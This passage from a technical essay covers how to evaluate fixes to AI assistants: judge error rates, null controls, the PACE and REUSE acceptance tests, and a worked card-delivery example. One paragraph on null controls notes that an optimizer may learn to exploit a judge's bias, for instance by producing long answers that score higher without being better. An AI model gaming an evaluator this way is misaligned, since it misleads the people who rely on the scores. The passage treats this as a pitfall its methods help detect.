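Repairing the evaluator can also go wrong. The mistake about codes happened when the judge's input included a preview of the query's results, so Liu and colleagues removed the preview. This cleared 93 of the 98 false flags of that type, but the share of bad queries that the judge missed rose from 14% to 60%. Replacing the judge with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, worked much better. It agreed with the human labels about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at about 1/300 of the cost per call.

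At MagicSchool, reducing the judges' false alarms apparently didn't make them miss the worst failures. Rohlfs and colleagues report that all 21 revised judges caught every severe failure in their synthetic tests, whereas one of the original judges caught only 73%. The test failures were deliberately unambiguous, so real ones may be harder to catch.

### Comparing the old and new systems

After a fix, the team should make fresh runs of both versions on the cases that prompted it, so that the original bad luck affects neither version. The acceptance rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires independent fresh runs of the current and candidate agents. This takes two runs per case, or more if the system is erratic. VERSE's two-pass rule takes less compute, but it doesn't include fresh runs of the old version.

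Testing whether a fix works beyond the original cases requires held-out cases, not just fresh runs of the originals. Hu and Tang's audit on 64 held-out cases was right on average but too imprecise to detect small gains. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that 60% of 90 studies of systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection. The figure was 45% in a smaller sample coded by a person instead of with AI assistance.

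The team also needs to rerun cases that used to pass, again with both versions. Some of those cases passed partly by luck, so some will fail next time even if the fix broke nothing. Suppose half of an assistant's conversations always pass and the other half pass half the time. Of those that passed once, a third are unreliable, so one in six will fail on a rerun of the unchanged system. A team that reran only the new version would blame the fix for these failures. The team also needs to rerun enough cases, because even if none of 100 reliable cases breaks, the true breakage rate could be as high as 3%.

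None of these comparisons removes a bias that the evaluator applies to both versions. A second evaluator helps only to the extent that its bias differs from the first's. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap with a number λ, which is 0 if the second evaluator's errors are unrelated to the first's bias and 1 if it has the same bias. If the first evaluator's bias makes it overstate an improvement by 10 points and λ is 0.6, the second will overstate it by 6 points.

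### Null controls

A null control runs the whole repair cycle with changes that can't help. The team might resubmit the unchanged prompt under new names, or give the optimizer feedback from other cases. Any gain measured this way is an estimate of the gain from selection alone.

Chen and colleagues calculated the result for a simple cycle in October 2026. It scores a starting system and 99 proposals, none of them better or worse than the start, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. If the errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, each of the first i scores is equally likely to be the highest. The latest one therefore sets a record with probability 1/i, and the expected number of accepted proposals is

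1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

If the errors are also bell-shaped with a standard deviation of σ, the final score will on average be 2.5σ above the first. If σ is 4 points, the team would report a 10-point gain from changes that did nothing. The number of acceptances grows slowly with the number of proposals, so even a thousand useless proposals would yield only about 6.5 acceptances.

The real number could be lower, because proposals tested on the same cases share some of their random error. If all the errors were identical, no useless proposal would ever be accepted. This is a good reason to run the control instead of relying on the formula.

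A full null control can double the work in a cycle, though a team doesn't need to repeat it for every fix. It also fails to detect gains that come from exploiting the evaluator. If a judge scores long answers higher, an optimizer with real feedback may learn to produce them, while the control's optimizer, which gets shuffled feedback, may not. The real cycle would then beat the control without improving the answers.

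### The PACE acceptance test

PACE (ZayxShawn, June 2026) is a test for deciding whether to keep a change. It runs the old and new systems on the same cases and ignores those where both pass or both fail. It treats each remaining case as a bet that the new system will win.

The stake starts at 1. With the standard settings, each win multiplies it by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The team accepts the change if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the cases run out first. Eight wins without a loss are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one loss, the new system needs ten wins.

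If the change is no better than the old system, each bet is at best fair, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can check the stake after every case and stop at any time without weakening this guarantee, whereas doing so would weaken the guarantee of an ordinary significance test.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on prompts for small Qwen2.5 models. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that an edit could remove. Accepting every change that scored better led to about three acceptances per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes didn't help on separate cases. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. With the larger model, accuracy rose by 74 points under PACE and by 54 when accepting every higher-scoring change, though with five runs the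 difference could be chance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases did as well as PACE here, so the benefit didn't depend on PACE's betting method.

When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run, the looser rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under the looser rule and none under PACE.

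These results look better than Hu and Tang's, in which stricter acceptance rules didn't reliably improve whole runs. The likely reason is that ZayxShawn's experiments offered either a large gain or almost none, which suits a strict test. Small gains are harder to detect. With the standard bet, the stake tends to shrink unless the new system wins more than 63% of the cases on which the two differ. A change that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but PACE would reject it more than half the time even with unlimited cases. A smaller bet would fix this but slow decisions down. ZayxShawn also advises against using PACE when gains are likely to be tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a bad change.

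### When the same cases decide every change

PACE's guarantee applies to one change at a time, so a team that tests 100 useless changes should expect up to five false acceptances. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, that the guarantee assumes the change doesn't depend on the test cases. In a repair cycle, the results on those cases shape the next proposal, which can then do well because it fits those particular cases.

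One experiment tested a simplified version of PACE's rule, with a fixed number of cases, on programs that classify types of forest. In 30 runs with 2,000 test cases, the rule accepted 4 changes that failed to help on separate data, out of about 190. Always taking the best-scoring change led to 75 such acceptances. Reuse and repeated testing therefore did limited damage to the PACE-style rule in this experiment, although most teams have far fewer than 2,000 cases.

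Sun and colleagues propose a stricter method called REUSE. The optimizer receives only a pass or fail for each change, not its score or the test cases it failed. REUSE also divides the allowed error among all possible sequences of decisions. It made no false acceptances, and its final improvement was 7.0 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the PACE-style rule. But always taking the best-scoring change also reached 7.0, so the false acceptances didn't noticeably hurt the final program.

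REUSE requires much more evidence as a run goes on. With eight proposals per round and a 5% limit on the chance of any false acceptance, a change needs at least 10 wins without a loss to be accepted in the first round, and at least 40 in the 20th round after three acceptances. REUSE also requires separate cases for learning about failures, because the optimizer can't look at the cases used to decide whether to accept a change.

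### Estimating a judge's error rates

A team that wants to know how many outputs are bad can correct the judge's total using human labels. Let F be the share of all outputs the judge fails. As before, h is the share of bad outputs it fails and f the share of good ones. The share of outputs that are really bad is then

b = (F − f) / (h − f)

If h is 90%, f is 5% and the judge fails 13.5% of outputs, b is 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this old correction from medical testing to LLM judges, with confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in h and f. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels gave an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

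That is too wide for a system that rarely fails. If the judge fails 5.85% of outputs and f is 5%, the formula gives b = 1%. If f is actually 3%, b is 3.3%, and 100 labelled good outputs are too few to reliably distinguish those values of f. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons and found that none was accurate enough for the correction to beat estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

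The labels need to be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates estimated from imperfect labels measure agreement with the labeler. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and a reviewer labels all of them bad but also mislabels 5% of the good ones. A judge that actually catches 90% of the bad outputs would then seem to catch only 64%.

### Error rates among the worst cases

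The correction also assumes that h and f stay the same wherever the team applies them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where they didn't. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Fiedler recommends labelling answers from each model and checking whether the error rates differ. If a fix changes how an assistant writes, the old and new versions need the same check, which doubles the labelling.

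Error rates can also vary with the kind of case. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and then averaging. This requires labels for each group.

If a team labels only flagged cases, every good output in its sample is one that the judge failed, so f would appear to be 100%. To estimate h and f, the team must choose cases without regard to the judge's verdict, or correct for how it chose them. Even then, those rates don't directly give the share of the very worst-scored cases that are real failures, because the judge's errors may be concentrated there. Liu and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.42 between their original judge and human reviewers on randomly chosen queries, but only 0.04 on a set drawn mostly from flagged ones. Some of that drop would occur even with constant error rates, because the set contained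 so many flags. A team deciding what to do about the worst 20 cases would learn more from labelling some of them than from a precise error rate for typical cases.

### Twenty flagged cases and time to read twenty conversations

Suppose a card-delivery assistant has handled 1,000 conversations, and a team has collected the 20 worst-scored ones. A reviewer has time to read 20 conversations in all, but reruns and extra judgments cost little. The results below are invented.

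One case is flagged because the assistant allegedly sent a card to the wrong address. The team pauses automatic card orders and has the reviewer read that case at once. The reviewer finds that the address was correct, so the team resumes card orders.

Of the other 19 cases, 4 have cut-off transcripts, and only one of these still looks bad when the team scores the full transcript. The team then scores the remaining 16 cases three more times each and ignores the original scores. Five now get ordinary scores, which leaves 11. The judge's stated reason for the bad score is an invented delivery date in 6 of these, skipped address verification in 4, and the assistant's tone in 1.

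The reviewer reads three of the delivery-date cases, three of the verification cases, the complaint about tone, and two of the five cases that dropped out, bringing the total to 10 readings. The delivery dates all match the tracking data, so the team corrects the judge and rescores the other three cases. The skipped verifications are real failures. The tone is clumsy but acceptable, and the two cases that dropped out are fine. The team therefore has one repair to make, but would have made several if it had taken the list literally.

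Before editing the prompt, the team writes down how it will decide whether to keep the change. It then runs both the old and new versions ten times on each of the four verification inputs, once on each of 30 held-out conversations that require verification, and once on each of 100 conversations that used to pass, for a total of 340 runs. On the held-out conversations, the old version skips verification 13 times and the new one 3 times. The new version does better in 11 conversations and worse in 1, which would take PACE's stake to 43. Of the 100 conversations that used to pass, 6 fail with the old version and 7 with the new, which is no sign of serious breakage.

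The reviewer uses the last 10 readings to compare five pairs of old and new replies without knowing which is which. This might help the team notice if the new replies won only because their wording raised the judge's scores. At the earlier price of $20 per reading, the whole review costs $400, less than one unnecessary $500 repair.

### Acting before a failure is confirmed

Pausing card orders was reasonable even though the flag was false. The earlier threshold for repairs, C / L, also applies to temporary measures, where C is the cost of the measure and L is the harm a real fault would do before anyone could confirm it.

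Suppose confirming a fault takes a day, and a real fault would do $10,000 of harm in that time. If the pause costs $300, it is justified when there is at least a 3% chance that the fault is real, so it would be justified even if four out of five of the judge's flags were wrong. Shutting down the whole assistant at a cost of $8,000 a day would require an 80% chance, so the team would do better to read the case first.

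Early action should be narrow and easy to undo, like sending card orders to a human for approval. A hasty prompt edit is a poor emergency measure because it may not stop the harm and could break other replies. The team should also set a time to review the approval step, or a false alarm could keep delaying customers' cards after the reason for the step is forgotten.
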